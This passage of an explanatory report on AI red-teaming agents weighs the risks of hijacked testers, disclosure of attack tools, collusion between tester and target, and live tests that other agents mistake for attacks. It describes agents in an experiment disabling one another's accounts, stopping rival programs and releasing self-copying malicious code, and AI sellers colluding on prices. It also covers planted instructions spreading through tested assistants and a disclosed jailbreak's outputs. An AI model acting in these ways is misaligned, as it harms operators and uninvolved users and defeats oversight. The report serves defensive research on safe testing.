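| Connect to other systems | A way to attack outsiders | Inferred from the ability to run commands |
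| Write reports that others rely on | A false certificate of safety | ATOBench |

If a tester can only send messages and save a transcript, hijacking it can do little damage beyond making its report inaccurate. A tester that needs to run commands should do so on a disposable machine without valuable keys, and someone should independently repeat its important findings.

None of the targets in these experiments was an AI agent doing ordinary work, such as an office assistant, although a language model wrote the honeypot's replies in AgentTrap. The same attack should work when an adversarial agent tests such an assistant, because the attacker's model reads the assistant's replies just as it read the replies of these targets. The assistant would not have to be hostile, since it could repeat an instruction from a document that someone else had planted. This is an inference, but it follows closely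 from how the attack works.

### Attack tools in other hands

A successful test leaves behind material that someone else could use. Its logs may contain working attacks and the passwords or private data they extracted. A library of attacks is even easier to reuse. A trained attacking agent is the most useful, because it can look for new weaknesses after the developer fixes the old ones.

AI Now's attack worked unchanged on models from two companies, and the adversarial drivers described earlier were still partly effective against new targets. Stolen or published material could therefore be useful to attackers, but these results don't measure how often anyone misuses it.

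Security researchers usually handle this through coordinated disclosure. They tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair (90 days is a common limit), and then publish. Rynning reported the weakness in CAI this way, and the paper describes defences along with the attacks. AI Now informed Anthropic and OpenAI, although the attack fell outside both companies' disclosure policies. Its public code replaces the malicious program with a harmless one, and researchers can ask for the original.

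Dreadnode released its results on Meta's Llama Scout without first coordinating with Meta. Help Net Security reports that the paper reproduced some of the model's outputs word for word, including malicious code and steps for making chemicals. Dheekonda replied that the work was meant for awareness and research. He argued that the attack techniques were already public and that organisations need to test their systems before real attackers do. He had not checked whether later versions of the model resist the same attacks.

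His argument justifies publishing the techniques better than it justifies publishing the outputs. Developers can learn from the type of attack and its success rate, but chemical instructions help few readers defend anything. Llama Scout is an open model, so people can keep running old copies after Meta releases a fix. Waiting 90 days would therefore have protected people less than it does with an online service, which its owner can update for everyone. That is a reason to leave out dangerous details permanently rather than delay publication.

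Secrecy also makes defenses harder to test, because defenders who cannot obtain realistic attackers have to build their own or test against weak ones. When Pasquini and colleagues wanted to test Mantis in 2024, they found only three publicly available attack agents. They suspected that other developers had withheld theirs for fear of misuse or legal liability. Two teams said they could not share their code at the time, and Pasquini's team had to extend one of the public agents before it could attack without human help.

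By 2026, the AgentTrap experiment could use eight public agents, although one, Claude Code, is a general programming tool, so keeping one more ordinary attack agent secret would achieve little. The case is stronger for restricting an attacker trained to defeat a particular product, at least until the developer has fixed the weaknesses it finds. Researchers could publish the method, the kind of weakness and the success rate, and share the attacks themselves only with the developer and with testers whose identity they have checked. They should also remove extracted secrets from any logs they share.

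### When tester and target run on the same model

Hammond and colleagues define collusion as cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete, such as rival sellers in a market. They list collusion in "adversarial safety schemes" among the risks of multi-agent systems. These schemes use one AI system to test or oppose another, so they fail if the two systems collude. They also warn that similar agents may fail in the same way at the same time.

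A tester and target built from the same model could produce a misleadingly good result because they might cooperate or share blind spots. Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 possible tricks and falls for the other 20. If it can invent only the tricks it recognises, then as a tester it will find no weakness in a copy of itself. A different model that knows a random 80 of the 100 would find about 16 of the 20 that the first model misses.

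Real models are less limited than this, because an agent can fall for a trick it knows how to play. In Zhang and Yang's privacy tests, the attacker and defender both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and the search still found serious leaks. A test can evidently be useful even when both agents share a model, but a different attacker might have found other leaks.

Anthropic has evidence that copies of a model often make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents gave their first story the same title. Agents with different tasks and histories would probably vary more.

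In a search for software flaws, separate Mythos Preview agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws, while a coordinated group running the same model found 266 using about four times as much text. Anthropic calls the two approaches largely complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common, but those 12 are more than half of what the separate agents found. Changing how a tester works can still uncover some weaknesses that the same model missed.

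Anthropic also observed actual collusion in a game where three to eight agents sold goods and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched one another's prices by watching a public list. In a repeated game where cooperation would have benefited them, however, agents acted alike without cooperating, all betraying one another at the same time.

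Using separate models with opposed objectives should reduce these risks, but may not eliminate them. The sellers gained from collusion, whereas an adversary rewarded only when its target fails has no incentive to protect it. However, many attackers work from written instructions without any training reward, so they may not pursue their objective very hard. Separate models are also less likely to share exactly the same blind spots, but they can still have a weakness in common, as AI Now's attack showed by working on models from two companies.

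None of these experiments directly measured whether testers test copies of themselves less harshly. A researcher could measure this by pairing each tester with each target. The invented figures below show how often each target fails.

| | Target running on model A | Target running on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tester running on model A | 20% | 50% |
| Tester running on model B | 40% | 50% |

Tester B does 10 points worse against target A than against target B, which suggests that A is a somewhat harder target, while tester A does 30 points worse. The extra 20 points would be a warning that A is a poor tester of itself. Transcripts could help explain why. A tester that keeps trying attacks the target recognises probably has a blind spot, while one that drops a promising attack may be holding back.

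Collusion between a tester and its target is a plausible risk, but its size will remain unknown until someone runs such experiments. Adding a tester from another developer is a fairly easy precaution that protects against shared blind spots whether or not the agents deliberately collude.

### When other agents mistake a test for an attack

A testing agent in a shared system may meet agents that don't know it has permission to be there. Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting one program in different languages, described earlier, gives some idea of how they might react. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It was not a red-teaming study, and none of the agents were told to attack.

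Each agent had its own virtual machine and worked for up to four hours on the program, which ran on a fourth machine. Once the agents took one another for saboteurs, they disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly stopped rival programs, and released malicious code that copied itself.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended. An episode ended in "force" if one agent locked the others out, in "passivity" if all but one gave up, and in "truce" if they all agreed on a solution.

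| Models | How the conflicts ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never ended |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most ended within two hours |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, or about 118 of 120 |

The figure for Mythos 5 makes its behaviour look gentler than it was. In some runs with both Mythos models, one agent locked out the others before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can act forcefully more quickly. An operator could therefore suffer a serious interruption in a run that counts as peaceful.

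These agents started to fight although nobody had meant any harm. An undeclared tester that actually deletes files or stops programs would give them more reason to be suspicious. Some would probably retaliate against the tester, or against an innocent agent they blamed by mistake. The damage could reach users who have nothing to do with the test.

The inference is weaker for a tester that only sends deceptive messages, since it would not directly block anyone's work. Anthropic's three agents also ran on the same model and had unusual freedom. They could change accounts on the shared machine, and no person stepped in during the conflict. Limiting the target agents' permissions also makes a live test safer, because an agent that cannot lock others out could not retaliate in the same way.

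Retaliation can also spoil the result. If a tester wants to know whether an assistant will leak a password, but the assistant tries to disable the tester's account instead, the test no longer measures the intended weakness. Security software may react as well. Mantis would strike back at a red-teaming agent as it would at a malicious one. Help Net Security notes that red-teaming agents act much like malicious ones, and that tools for detecting their activity are underdeveloped.

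Telling the other agents which agent is the tester would avoid much of this, but it would change what the test measures. Agents might become more careful because they know they are being tested, or more compliant because they think no harm can result. If an assistant leaks information in 30% of undeclared attempts and 10% of declared ones, the declared test understates the leak rate by a factor of three. A developer can measure this difference by running both versions of the test on an isolated copy of the system.

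If agents followed a general rule to tolerate declared tests, a real attacker could exploit it by claiming to be a tester. The declaration therefore needs proof that an outsider cannot forge, such as a digital signature that the security software checks. The target agents don't have to see the declaration during the test.

In a live system, the most practical arrangement is probably to tell the people responsible for it about the test, but not the agents. Those people can then distinguish the test from a real intrusion and stop the test if agents begin to retaliate. However, a test that the security staff know about cannot measure whether they would have noticed a real attack. To measure that, one or two senior people can know about the test and keep it from the rest of the staff.

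The tester could also identify itself once a conflict begins. Many of Anthropic's agents stopped fighting when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. It is unknown whether agents would accept a similar explanation from a tester that had deliberately attacked them.
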